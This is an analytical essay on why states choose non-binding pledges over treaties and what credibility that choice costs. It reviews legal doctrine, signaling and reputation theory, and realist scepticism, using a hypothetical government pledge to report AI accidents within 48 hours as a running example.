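# What credibility states give up when they make non-binding commitments instead of treaties

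## What makes an international promise binding, and what the law adds

Governments make promises to one another in two forms. A treaty is an agreement that the states making it intend international law to govern, whatever title they give it. A non-binding pledge is a political commitment, such as a declaration, communiqué or code of conduct, and a state that breaks one may anger its partners but does not break international law. The United Nations treaty database held more than fifty thousand entries by July 2005 (Raustiala, *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, 2005). Pledges are harder to count, because for a long time nobody had to register or publish them. For *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway gathered more than three thousand that the United States government had made over three decades, some of which they could get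 only by filing freedom-of-information requests with more than twenty agencies. Meanwhile, the number of treaties that presidents sent to the US Senate fell from about 23 a year under Bill Clinton to about five a year under Barack Obama.

If pledges are replacing treaties, states may be losing something. The loss usually suggested is credibility, which means how likely others think a state is to keep its promise.

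Suppose two governments want to warn each other about accidents with advanced AI systems. Their lawyers could draft the promise like this:

> Each Party shall notify the other Party within 48 hours of any serious accident involving an advanced AI system. This Agreement shall enter into force once both Parties have ratified it.

Or like this:

> Each participant intends to notify the other within 48 hours of any serious accident involving an advanced AI system. This Declaration comes into effect today.

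Both texts cover the same accident and set the same deadline, and neither provides for inspectors. Usually no court can enforce the first, so if a partner gains more from it than from the second, the gain has to come from something other than court enforcement.

### How lawyers tell the two apart

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, defines a treaty in Article 2 as a written agreement between states "governed by international law", whatever its name. An agreement's title is therefore very little help in determining whether it is binding. Schachter (1977), in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, cited a list of thirty-nine names for binding treaties.

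On the usual view, an agreement is legally binding only if the parties intend it to be. Governments are often reluctant to state in writing that they do not intend to be bound. Schachter's main example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a sixty-page text on security, economic cooperation and human rights in Europe. Leaders and other high representatives of thirty-five countries signed it and declared their determination to act on it. The Soviet Union, Switzerland and Romania objected to an explicit statement in the text that it was not a treaty. The negotiators settled for a clause asking Finland to send the text to the United Nations and noting that it was "not eligible for registration" under Article 102 of the UN Charter, which covers the registration of treaties. A lawyer can infer from this clause that the Act is not a treaty, but a newspaper reader might not.

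Where the parties leave their intention unstated, lawyers read it from the drafting. Hollis (2020), in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, drew up guidelines on this for the Inter-American Juridical Committee, a legal advisory body of the Organization of American States. Treaties tend to have "parties" who "shall", "must" or "undertake", and they close with clauses on consent to be bound, entry into force and denunciation. Pledges tend to have "participants" who "should", "seek" or "intend", and they "come into effect". The entry-into-force clause is a useful clue because it often marks a second step after signature. A state may sign first and ratify later, and only then does the treaty bind it in full. (Between the two steps it must still avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.)

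None of these clues is conclusive. Hollis warns that no particular word settles whether an agreement is binding, and drafters can weaken "shall" by writing "shall work towards". Some states and tribunals use a different test, judging an agreement by its text, subject and context without asking what its authors privately intended. Official conduct can mislead too. The US State Department published the 1945 Yalta Agreement in its series of executive agreements, but told Japan in 1956 that the text was only a statement of common purposes, with no legal effect in transferring territory.

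So partners sometimes disagree about whether an agreement they have signed is binding. Bradley and colleagues report that in the 1990s the United States regarded certain defence memoranda as binding, while Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom regarded them as political. Similarly, the United States called the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran non-binding, while Iran called it binding. Still, Raustiala thinks scholars make too much of the hard cases, since most agreements are clearly either binding or non-binding, as the two drafts above are.

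### What comes only with the binding version

The law first adds a duty to perform. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires the parties to carry out a treaty in good faith, and Article 27 bars a state from using its domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. A government that missed the 48-hour deadline could not defend itself by pointing to a secrecy statute.

A treaty is also harder to leave than a declaration, which a government can drop by announcing that it has changed its mind. A state can leave a treaty only on the treaty's own terms or those of the Convention. If the treaty has no exit clause, by default a state cannot withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then the state must give twelve months' notice. A change of circumstances is a ground for leaving only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were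 an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they have left to perform. Negotiators can write an easier exit into the treaty, but doing so reduces a treaty's advantage over a declaration.

Breaching a treaty also has legal consequences. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a "material" breach, meaning that it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose or repudiates the treaty improperly, the other may suspend or end the treaty. This right adds less than it seems to, because a state is already free to stop keeping its side of a non-binding pledge. The larger difference is state responsibility, the body of rules on what a state owes after a wrongful act. Under these rules, the victim of a treaty breach, unlike the victim of a broken pledge, may claim reparation and take countermeasures, which are steps that would ordinarily be unlawful,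 such as withholding something it owes the violator under a different agreement.

Treaties also often need a legislature's approval. For what American law calls a treaty, two-thirds of the senators present must consent, and in 2015 Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee that getting one through had become "physically impossible". But a state can also make a binding agreement without a legislative vote. Under international law, a signature alone can bind a state if the negotiators agree that it will, and American presidents make many binding "executive agreements" without the Senate's two-thirds vote. A partner that wants the reassurance of a legislative vote therefore has to ask for one in addition to a binding agreement.

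### How seldom anyone can enforce it

Access to a court is the least dependable advantage of a treaty, though it is the one most people think of first. The Vienna Convention lets one state take another to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, only over whether a treaty conflicts with one of the few rules that no agreement may depart from. Other disputes about ending or invalidating a treaty go to conciliation. The Convention provides no court for a simple failure to perform, so a state can sue over one only if the parties have accepted a court's jurisdiction elsewhere.

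Even then the defendant may not cooperate, as the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests* judgment (1974) shows. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific, basing the court's authority partly on a 1928 treaty for the peaceful settlement of disputes. France replied by letter that the court manifestly lacked jurisdiction, and stayed away from the hearings. In June the court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the applicants' territory while the case was pending. France tested again that July and August, and between June and September 1974, according to the summary of the parallel suit, the court's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*. In January 1974 France also gave notice that it was withdrawing from the 1928 treaty.

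One case cannot show how often courts fail, and lawyers disagree about enforcement more generally. Baxter, in *International Law in "Her Infinite Variety"* (1980), argued that the great majority of treaty norms can be enforced through known mechanisms, including international tribunals and national courts. Bradley and colleagues emphasize the informal pressures of coordination, reciprocity and reputation, and observe that these work in much the same way on many non-binding agreements. Both can be right, because a rule may be enforceable in principle but seldom come before a judge.

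A treaty without a court can still be law under either view. Baxter insisted that international rules create obligations even when no sanction backs them, and Raustiala points out that many rules of constitutional law are also unlikely to reach a judge. These arguments support the legal status of treaties, but they don't help a worried partner judge whether the call will come within 48 hours.

### What a non-binding text can still do

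In the classic account of non-binding agreements, Schachter argued that a state that breaks one faces no claim for reparation and no judicial remedy. He held that this was true in practice and not only by definition, since there had been more than a few such agreements and no sign that anyone had treated a breach as grounds for legal sanctions. This does not mean that the parties may act as though they had agreed nothing. Schachter quoted Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, who told the Senate that some American undertakings in the 1975 Sinai disengagement agreements were not binding commitments but engaged the good faith of the United States for as long as the circumstances behind them lasted.

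Schachter thought political commitments have two effects. Officials are supposed to treat the commitment as an instruction and adjust laws and practices to fit, and the state's partners gain standing to complain. A state that has signed a text on its treatment of dissidents, for example, can no longer reply that the matter is nobody else's business. Such agreements can last. In 1908 Japan agreed to restrain the emigration of labourers to the United States, on the understanding that Washington would not pass discriminatory laws to exclude Japanese immigrants. The two governments observed this "gentlemen's agreement", which was probably non-binding, until Congress passed such a law in 1924.

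Pledges can also acquire legal force later. States may copy them into treaties or statutes, or use them to interpret an existing treaty. Schachter also suggested that estoppel, the principle that stops a party from going back on a position others have relied on, could apply to pledges. His example was a government that joins an informal deal on sharing out seats in an international body and then challenges the election held under it. This is the weakest part of his case, because Bradley and colleagues find that state practice has not established that estoppel applies to such pledges.

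The way the suit against France ended is the strongest support for the idea that informal words can bind. In the summer and autumn of 1974, French officials said repeatedly that the atmospheric tests were about to stop. A note to New Zealand in June said that the coming series would be the last "in the normal course of events". In July the president told a press conference, without that qualification, that the round would be the last, and in October the defence minister confirmed that he had also omitted the qualification. Australia's attorney-general nonetheless told the Senate that the country had no legal protection against further tests.

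The International Court of Justice disagreed, by nine votes to six in the New Zealand case. The judges held that a state can bind itself by a public statement if it intends to be bound, even if nobody offers anything in return or accepts the promise. The statement can be oral, because form "is not decisive". France had addressed the world and had to assume that other states might rely on what it said. It was therefore legally obliged to stop and could not arbitrarily reconsider. Since the applicants now had what they wanted, the court saw nothing left to decide.

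Not every declaration is legally binding. The judges themselves called for a restrictive reading of statements that limit a state's freedom, and in two 1986 cases the court found no legal undertaking in other declarations. The International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006), a set of principles from the UN's body of legal experts, requires "clear and specific terms". The Commission also admitted that in practice it is often hard to tell whether an obligation comes from what the speaker intended or from what the listeners were led to expect. When states write that they "intend" to notify and that they mean to create no legal rights, a court has very little basis for finding an obligation.

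### Form is not precision, depth or monitoring

Whether a promise is binding is separate from whether it is strict, demanding or supervised, though people often conflate them. Precision is how exactly the text specifies the conduct, depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway, and monitoring is what anyone does to check compliance. Raustiala separates legal form from depth and monitoring but leaves precision aside, because an exact rule is not always better than a loose standard that an institution can fill in later.

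These properties can occur in any combination. Schachter noted that treaties of friendship and cultural cooperation can be very vague and still be clearly binding. The Basel Committee, whose accords set capital standards for banks, states that its conclusions were never meant to have legal force. The promise to report AI accidents would be precise in either draft. It would be shallow for a government that already publishes such reports and deep for one that hides them.

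This matters when interpreting the evidence. If states keep their treaties more often than their pledges, the treaty form may be the reason. Or the treaties may have had inspectors, or governments may have agreed to "shall" only where they already planned to comply. To isolate the effect of legal form, we would need to compare two promises that differ in nothing else, like the pair above, and governments rarely make such pairs.

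### What the partner might be buying

The remaining candidates all depend on what a state loses by making or breaking a promise. Breach cost is all the harm a state suffers for breaking its word, including damage to its reputation, retaliation and trouble at home. A costly signal is an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state without those intentions would find it too burdensome. Spending a year winning over a hostile legislature might be one. Cheap talk is a statement that a state loses nothing by making or going back on.

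One view is that a treaty makes a government's promise more credible because the government has to get it ratified, accept limits on leaving, and take on a legal duty it would be embarrassed to violate.

Sceptics answer that no authority above states can make them keep any promise. On this view, states keep the promises that suit them, and it makes little difference whether the text says "shall" or "intends to".

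Others think that soft pledges influence states' behavior by shaping what they expect of one another. The simplest case is coordination, where each side mainly wants to match what the other does. Guzman and Meyer argue in *International Soft Law* (2010) that a focal point (an obvious solution on which everyone can settle) may be enough to produce compliance in such cases, though they rank this as the least significant of their four explanations for soft law. A declaration could easily determine which office receives the accident report, but a focal point alone won't get a government to report an accident that embarrasses it.

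The last two views both imply that a state gives up little credibility by choosing a declaration over a treaty. The sceptic thinks a treaty would have carried hardly any, while the others think a pledge already carries much of what a treaty would. Finding that states keep treaties and pledges equally often would therefore not show which view is right. One would also have to know whether states keep either kind when doing so harms their interests.

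## How treaty form could make a promise believable

Suppose one of the two governments that promised to report AI accidents within 48 hours has just had an accident it would rather hide. A treaty will not force it to report, but the government would lose something if its partner found out that it had hidden the accident. If the partner knows in advance that this loss would be large enough to deter hiding an accident, it has a reason to believe the promise. Theories of treaty credibility differ mainly over where such losses come from and when a state incurs them.

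### What a state stakes on a treaty

One explanation is that a government stakes its national reputation when it makes a treaty, as Lipson (1991) argued in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*. This effect comes from what Lipson called a "long-standing convention", not from the treaty's wording alone. Governments treat a treaty as a more serious promise than a looser understanding, so breaking one damages a government's reputation more.

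Informal promises are less visible and more equivocal, which makes them easier to escape. A government's reputation can hardly suffer when nobody can say what rule it broke. For example, the CIA and Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, share information, but each also spies on the other side. Their governments have signed informal accords about this, starting with a secret one in 1951, but Lipson notes that these accords are too incomplete to always distinguish cheating from permitted spying.

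This example shows less about legal form than it seems to, because the spying accords are secret and vague as well as informal. An informal pledge need not be either. The 48-hour declaration could be public, and it sets a deadline. Lipson also counts as informal everything from oral deals to detailed executive agreements, many of which are binding in international law. Apart from secrecy and vagueness, only the convention itself is left to make treaty form more believable, and not everyone in government may share it. Raustiala cites a suggestion by the legal scholar Steven Ratner that many officials don't know the difference between hard and soft law, and often don't care.

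Reputation matters because governments will want more agreements later. Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, compares it to collateral. If a government breaks its word, potential partners will offer less for its next promise or refuse to deal with it. So a government with a good reputation has more to lose, and can get more in exchange for signing. But as Lipson points out, a state with a poor reputation risks little by staking it. Reputation is therefore least effective at making promises believable for the governments whose partners most need reassurance.

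Even a good reputation doesn't guarantee that a state will keep its promises. *The Cost of Credibility* (Guzman 2002) argues that losing its entire reputation might not deter a state with enough to gain from cheating. Outsiders also may not be able to tell which side is at fault without a ruling from a neutral tribunal, and few treaties provide for one. Of 100 treaties Guzman surveyed, only 20 required the parties to take disputes to a third party, and 12 of those were bilateral investment treaties.

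### When a higher breach cost changes what a state does

A made-up example shows what a penalty for breaking a promise can and cannot do. A government is either reliable or opportunist, and its partner cannot tell which. Either kind gains 10 from being trusted, because the partner then shares its own accident reports, and gets 0 if it stays out of the agreement. A reliable government would gain 1 by hiding an accident, and an opportunist would gain 6. The penalty for breaking the promise is 2 if it was a pledge and 8 if it was a treaty. The example assumes for now that the partner trusts any government that signs.

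The opportunist gets 10 if it keeps the pledge and 10 + 6 − 2 = 14 if it breaks it, so it signs and then breaks the pledge. Breaking the treaty would leave it with only 10 + 6 − 8 = 8, so under the treaty it reports the accident. The reliable government reports under either agreement, since breaking even the pledge would leave it with 10 + 1 − 2 = 9. Political scientists call the treaty's effect on the opportunist *constraint*, meaning that the agreement makes a state comply when it otherwise would not.

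So legal form changes conduct only when the temptation to cheat lies between the two breach costs, here 2 and 8. A government with a temptation of 1 keeps both kinds of promise, and one with a temptation of 20 breaks both. Guzman similarly divides cases into those where states comply whatever the agreement's design, those where they comply only because the design is stronger, and those where they cheat regardless.

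How much a partner loses by accepting a declaration instead of a treaty therefore depends on how strongly it expects the other government to be tempted to break its promise. If most AI accidents would embarrass that government only moderately, a treaty might often lead it to disclose accidents that it would hide under a declaration. But a treaty would rarely help if the accidents that matter are the ones a government would do almost anything to hide.

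The weak point in this reasoning is the gap between the 2 and the 8, which Guzman does not derive. He assumes that non-binding agreements affect states less than treaties do, all else equal, and infers that breaking a treaty must do a state more harm. That may well be true, but the model gives anyone who doubts that treaty form matters no reason to reconsider, because Guzman assumes the point in dispute.

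### Paying at the start instead

A state can also gain credibility by spending resources before anyone has broken a commitment. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a leader can convince other states that a threat or commitment is serious. The leader can tie hands by creating audience costs, which the leader will suffer at home for failing to follow through, or sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next.

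The consequences of breaching a treaty tie a government's hands by discouraging it from cheating after it joins. The effort of getting the treaty ratified is a sunk cost. Once a government has spent a year persuading its legislature, the year is gone whether or not it keeps the treaty, so the effort doesn't discourage cheating later. It can only deter would-be cheats from joining. Through this effect, called *screening*, only states that would have complied anyway join the agreement.

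To see screening on its own, weaken the treaty until it no longer constrains the opportunist. Let the breach cost be 4 instead of 8, and keep the other numbers. Here is what each government would get from joining, depending on what ratification costs it:

| Cost of ratifying | Reliable government | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Joins and complies: 10 | Joins and cheats: 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 |
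| 3 for both | Joins and complies: 10 − 3 = 7 | Joins and cheats: 10 + 6 − 4 − 3 = 9 |
| 11 for both | Stays out: joining would leave 10 − 11 = −1 | Joins and cheats: 10 + 6 − 4 − 11 = 1 |
| 3 for the reliable government, 13 for the opportunist | Joins and complies: 10 − 3 = 7 | Stays out: joining would leave 10 + 6 − 4 − 13 = −1 |

If ratifying takes away 3 from what each government gains, both still ratify. If it takes away 11, only the opportunist ratifies, because it gains 12 from joining and cheating, while the reliable government gains 10 from honest cooperation. A partner who worked this out would stop trusting any government that ratified. The reliable government ratifies and the opportunist stays out only in the last row, where ratifying takes away far more from the opportunist.

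With these numbers, a treaty that is hard to ratify is credible only if ratification is harder for governments that would cheat than for governments that would comply, or if membership is worth less to those that would cheat.

### Is ratification harder for governments that would cheat?

The best-known argument that ratification works as a signal concerns the United States. Presidents can usually make an executive agreement instead of a treaty, but Martin (2003) argues in *The President and International Commitments* that they sometimes seek the Senate's consent because doing so is a costly signal that they intend to comply.

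Martin's model predicts that agreements with high benefits should take the form of treaties. This fits the arithmetic, since an agreement worth 2 to a president cannot justify a ratification fight that costs 3. It also predicts that researchers should *not* find what purely domestic theories lead them to expect, namely that more reliable governments make more of their agreements as treaties. (Martin tested these predictions on American agreements from 1980 to 1999.)

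However, the theory is about legislative approval rather than whether an agreement is legally binding. If Martin is right, a partner who wants the signal should care more about the legislature's vote than about binding language in the text.

There is a reasonable argument that the Senate vote on a treaty is harder to win for an unreliable government. Suppose an American technology industry strongly opposes reporting its accidents. It will lobby the Senate to reject the treaty and later, after an accident, lobby the president not to report it. The president under the most pressure to cheat would therefore also face the hardest fight over ratification, and winning that fight would show that the industry can be defeated.

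But much of the burden of ratification seems to have little to do with reliability. Kelley and Pevehouse (2015), in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior*, argue that treaties compete for the Senate's time, so the burden depends on what else the president and the Senate could do with that time. They find that presidents are less likely to send treaties to the Senate when they have more support in Congress. We would expect the opposite if the main difficulty were winning over hostile senators. A president with a friendly Congress can pass more bills, and so gives up more of them when a treaty takes floor time. There is no obvious reason such a president would be more likely to cheat a foreign partner.

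A sunk cost is also evidence only of the intentions of the government that bore it. A president who spends a year on a treaty may be sincere, but the next president did not spend that year and may have won office by attacking the treaty. The breach cost falls on whichever government breaks the promise, which is a serious reason to prefer tying hands to sinking costs when an agreement needs to last through several elections.

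So ratification probably carries some information about whether a government will comply, but it looks like a noisy signal. A foreign partner would want to know what a ratification fight was about before taking much reassurance from it.

### Weak penalties combined with an entry cost

Real agreements rarely fit just one of Fearon's two types. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, raised this objection to Fearon's own example of mobilizing troops. A state pays for mobilization whatever happens, which makes it a sunk cost, but mobilization also ties the state's hands by improving its chances if war comes. In Fearon's models leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but in Slantchev's model, where one act both sinks costs and ties hands, bluffing is possible.

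Martin (2010) applied the same idea to agreements in *International Institutions*, describing most international institutions as weak commitment devices, whose penalties stop some members from cheating but not all. Alliance members, for example, break their commitments in wartime about 25% of the time, according to a 2003 estimate that Martin cites. Joining such an institution can also be burdensome, in which case joining sends a signal as well.

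In this model, every government faces the same entry cost, and governments differ only in how much they value cooperation. To adapt the earlier numbers, suppose that lasting cooperation is worth 14 to the reliable government and still 10 to the opportunist. Cheating would give either government 16 minus a breach cost of 4, or 12. The reliable government prefers 14 to 12 and complies, while the opportunist prefers 12 to 10 and cheats.

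If joining imposes a burden of 13 on both governments, the reliable one still gains 14 − 13 = 1, but the opportunist would end up with 12 − 13 = −1, so it stays out. Any burden between 12 and 14 has this effect, and Martin calls the corresponding range in the model a "sweet spot". Above 14, even the reliable government stays out, and below 12, some opportunists will join.

Below 12, the outcome depends on how suspicious the partner is. Suppose the partner gains 5 if cooperation lasts and loses 10 if the other government cheats. If it can't tell the two kinds of government apart, it should cooperate only when it thinks the chance of facing a reliable one is above two-thirds (the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain). A trusting partner will cooperate with every government that joins, and opportunists will take advantage of that trust.

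Now suppose the partner sees only a one-half chance that the government is reliable. If joining is free, the partner refuses to cooperate with anyone. An entry cost of 3 helps a little. In the model's equilibrium, half of the opportunists stay out, which raises the chance that a member is reliable to exactly two-thirds, and the partner cooperates with members a quarter of the time. An opportunist that joins can then expect a quarter of 12, or 3, which equals its entry cost. A reliable government can expect a quarter of 14, or 3.5, which leaves it with 0.5 after the entry cost.

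An entry cost that only the reliable government would accept does better, but that government still has to spend at least 12 to get something worth 14. A breach cost of more than 6 would make even the opportunist comply, so the partner could trust every government and none would incur the cost. Martin agrees that all states would be better off with penalties that strong.

Martin suggests that states don't create heavy penalties for cheating because the benefits of cooperation rise and fall, and in a bad year a state facing such a penalty might quit the institution altogether instead of cheating once and staying in.

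Another practical problem is that someone has to set the requirements for entry at the right level. An organization can adjust what it demands of new members before admitting them, but a foreign government cannot change how difficult it is to get a treaty through the US Senate. The US Constitution sets the two-thirds rule, and it would be a coincidence if that rule made ratification difficult enough to deter insincere presidents without also deterring sincere ones.

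### Why states sometimes choose the weaker promise

States often do without stronger penalties, which is puzzling if such penalties make promises more believable. Guzman explains this by looking at who receives what the violator loses.

When one company breaks a contract with another, it usually pays damages, which move money between them without changing their combined total. But suppose Russia and the United States agree to cut their nuclear stockpiles and Russia cheats. Russia loses reputation around the world, and the United States gains almost nothing from that loss except a better idea of how far to trust Russia next time. A treaty makes such violations rarer, but it increases the two countries' combined loss from each one that still happens.

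Guzman gives a numerical example about a clause that sends disputes to a tribunal, and says the same analysis applies to choosing a treaty over a non-binding text. Two countries have an environmental agreement. Each gets 5 if both comply and 0 if both cheat, and for simplicity they always do the same thing. Without the clause they comply half the time, so each can expect 2.5. With the clause, each loses 2 in reputation when they cheat. If compliance rises to 60%, each can expect 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2, which is worse than having no clause. At 70%, each can expect 2.9, so the clause is worth having.

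In this example, the stronger design is worthwhile only if it raises compliance by at least about 14 percentage points, to about 64%. The required improvement would be about 3 points if the countries would have complied 90% of the time without the clause, and about 23 points if they would have complied only 20% of the time. States therefore have the most reason to choose strong forms for promises they already expect to keep.

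Guzman's trade-off is therefore a reason to take seriously the earlier worry about compliance records, that governments may agree to "shall" mainly where they already planned to comply. Raustiala similarly argues that the states most likely to join an agreement are those that would have to change least under it.

Guzman somewhat overstates the contrast between treaties and private contracts, because a fight over a contract can also destroy value. Lipson cites an estimate that the legal battle between Texaco and Pennzoil over the purchase of Getty Oil cut the two oil companies' combined worth by about $3 billion, of which they regained roughly two-thirds after the final settlement. Sanctions between states are also not always a pure loss since, as Guzman allows, a government that retaliates against a cheating trade partner may gain political support at home, even while the retaliation hurts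 its own citizens.

Still, the main difference holds, because states almost never agree to pay each other money damages. Damages would let them raise the penalty for cheating without adding to their joint losses, and Guzman thinks international tribunals should use them more. He admits he cannot explain why states avoid them. Perhaps they think a violator would not pay, or perhaps paying or accepting the money would be too embarrassing politically.

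### Flexibility and other aims

A more common explanation for pledges is that states want flexibility. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), which Guzman quotes, argues that states may not understand a problem well enough to foresee how a legal commitment would affect them. States can adapt a softer agreement to their own circumstances.

Guzman finds this largely unconvincing. Each state wants flexibility for itself but also wants its partner to keep its word, and a text that both can easily break is worth less to both. Extra room to cheat would help only if the penalties for violating treaties were too severe, and international sanctions are generally too weak for that. States that want a way out can also write one into a treaty, such as an escape clause for an economic crisis or a right to leave at short notice.

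Guzman is right that a state can get flexibility without giving up treaty form. But Abbott and Snidal's point still holds, at least in part, because negotiators can't write a good escape clause without knowing roughly what they might need to escape from. Two governments negotiating over AI accidents may not know what the serious accidents of the next decade will look like, or which of them they will badly want to keep secret. A right to leave at short notice avoids that problem, but removes much of what a treaty adds to a declaration.

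States also choose between treaties and informal agreements for reasons that have little to do with convincing a foreign partner. Lipson notes that informal agreements are quicker and quieter, and that one resolved the Cuban missile crisis. They also let a government avoid a ratification vote it might lose. Guzman accepts that domestic politics is part of the explanation, though his model leaves it out.

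Domestic politics can also push a government towards a treaty. Interest groups that lobby for an agreement typically want it to be as binding as possible, while groups that oppose it may prefer no agreement, and a non-binding pledge can be a compromise between them. Abbott and Snidal add that an executive can use a treaty to commit its own legislature and agencies. In 2002, for example, the United States and Russia signed a treaty on reducing their strategic nuclear weapons, which the White House described as codifying cuts that Presidents Bush and Putin had already announced. Raustiala records that the Senate and the Russian Duma approved it the following year. If the aim was partly to hold later governments to the cuts, the treaty could have been useful even though each president already believed the other.

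A partner who receives a declaration instead of a treaty therefore can't conclude much from that alone. The other government may be planning to cheat, but it may also be in a hurry, or short of votes in its legislature. Its refusal to sign anything binding would be more worrying if it had both the votes and the time.

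## Why sceptics call pledges cheap talk, and when talk still matters

Guzman's argument works only if breaking a treaty hurts a government more than breaking a pledge does. The earlier example simply assumed this, setting the harm at 8 for a treaty and 2 for a pledge. Many sceptics agree that breaking a pledge does a government little harm, but they think the same is true of breaking a treaty. If they are right, a pledge is little more than cheap talk, and a treaty is not much better.

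### Rules that follow power

*The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer 1994) is the best-known realist statement of this view. Mearsheimer assumes that no authority stands above states, that every state can harm the others, and that none can be sure what the others intend. Each state therefore worries that its partner will cheat. It also worries that a partner who keeps the deal will gain more from it, because that partner may later become an enemy. By "institutions" Mearsheimer means sets of rules for how states should cooperate and compete, which states usually write into international agreements. He thinks the most powerful states shape these rules to suit themselves, and that the rules then have "minimal influence on state behavior".

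Mearsheimer accepts that rivals can strike deals that roughly reflect the distribution of power and address each side's worries about cheating, and he cites the superpowers' Cold War arms control agreements as examples. His claim is about why states cooperate. On his account, a government would hesitate to report an AI accident if the report would help a rival more than it helped the government, whether the agreement said "shall" or "intends to".

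Mearsheimer's argument applies to treaties as well as declarations, though people who quote it against declarations often miss this. He does not distinguish between binding and non-binding rules. The European institutions he discusses include NATO, which rests on a treaty, and the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, which produced the Helsinki Final Act. Bradley and colleagues note that the conference's successor rests on non-binding agreements. If neither kind of rule changes much, a government gives up little by choosing the non-binding kind.

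As an invented example, suppose a realist thinks the other government would report a serious accident 40% of the time with no agreement, 42% under a declaration and 45% under a treaty. Choosing the declaration over the treaty then gives up 3 percentage points. Someone who believes in treaties might put the figures at 40%, 45% and 80%, in which case the same choice gives up 35 points. So a critic can't consistently say that states break treaties whenever it suits them and also that states give up a great deal by choosing a declaration over a treaty.

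Events have gone against some of strict realism's predictions. Keohane and Martin (1995) replied that Mearsheimer had predicted that NATO might disintegrate and the European Community weaken once the Soviet threat was gone, when both were expanding. The objection is fair, but it shows only that an institution can outlive the balance of power that produced it, not that its members keep promises they would rather break. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) still describes great-power competition as endemic.

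### What a good compliance record can hide

States mostly keep their treaties, which seems to be a more direct problem for realism. By the early 1990s a group of scholars had reported that compliance was generally good and that enforcement had little to do with it. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the finding but not the optimistic conclusion drawn from it.

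They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that rehearses less may choose easier music. States choose their treaties too, and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect everyone to break.

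The board member would have to allow for the difficulty of the music to learn anything from the mistakes. The equivalent for treaties is depth, meaning how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and his co-authors admit that any estimate of depth is crude, because nobody can observe what states would have done otherwise.

They also used a model of tariffs to show why depth matters. Two countries each charge a 100% tariff when they are not cooperating. They can agree to cut their tariffs by the same amount, and if one cheats, the other punishes it by going back to high tariffs for some number of periods. A larger cut brings both countries larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. Even the permanent end of cooperation cannot deter cheating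 on a cut larger than 37.19%.

That figure depends on the model's assumptions, including that a country values a gain in the next period at 95% of the same gain now. It does not show how far real tariffs could fall. More generally, deeper promises need harsher punishments, which makes a high compliance rate hard to interpret.

The model does not include legal form. A country decides whether to cheat based on how it expects its partner to respond, so changing "intends to" to "shall" would matter only if it made that response more severe. It might, since a treaty breach, unlike a broken pledge, entitles the victim to take countermeasures. But many governments with that right would still rather not start a quarrel. Enforcing a shallow promise takes little punishment, so a declaration should work about as well as a treaty.

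People often overstate the selection argument. It shows that good compliance is only weak evidence that treaties change behaviour, but it doesn't show that they have no effect. States that comply with undemanding treaties might also comply with demanding ones.

### A treaty's legal status and its legislative vote

The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner applied this scepticism to international law itself in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* (Blandford 2011) quotes their view that states keep treaties for "the same basic reason" that they keep non-legal agreements, which is that they fear retaliation, some loss of reputation, or a breakdown in coordination. In their view, a state has no extra motive to comply just because international law governs an agreement.

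Goldsmith and Posner accept that treaties can be more informative than pledges. If a treaty needs the consent of a legislature, the partner learns from a vote in favour that support for the promise extends beyond the leader who signed it. As in Martin's argument about the Senate, the information comes from the vote, and a legislature could also vote to endorse a declaration. On this view, a government that chooses a declaration gives up whatever credibility the vote would have added, or almost nothing if the binding version wouldn't have gone to a vote either.

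### One reputation or several

Goldsmith and Posner accept that reputation gives states a reason to keep both binding and non-binding promises, so it matters how much a broken promise damages a state's reputation. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that established states have several reputations. The traditional view is that a state has a single reputation for keeping its word, so breaking one agreement damages all its others. At the time, for instance, the United States was behind on its United Nations dues but had paid its NATO bills. Officials at each organization planned around how the United States treated them and had no reason to care about its average record.

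The burden of keeping a promise rises and falls, and a state breaks an agreement when that burden exceeds what the agreement is worth to it. On this reasoning, its partners should then lose confidence only in agreements that face similar pressures and that the state values no more than the one it broke. If a government hid an AI accident to avoid embarrassment, its partners would have good reason to doubt its promise to disclose a cyberattack, but no reason to doubt its promise about fishing quotas.

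The same reasoning suggests that officials exaggerate how much one failure damages a state's credibility elsewhere. When a few Haitian security men turned away American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince, a US policymaker reportedly lamented the blow to American credibility. Downs and Jones think it would never have occurred to German officials to doubt America's security guarantee to Germany, because they knew Washington valued Germany far more than Haiti.

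Major partners learn very little from a breach against a minor partner, so reputation protects small states less than large ones, even though small states need the protection more. The damage from a breach is usually limited, but an early breach can hurt new states, and states with a radically new form of government, across many subjects because they have no separate record for each one. Downs and Jones also expect breaches in trade and security to spread further than breaches of environmental or human rights promises, since a recession or a war affects many kinds of agreement at once.

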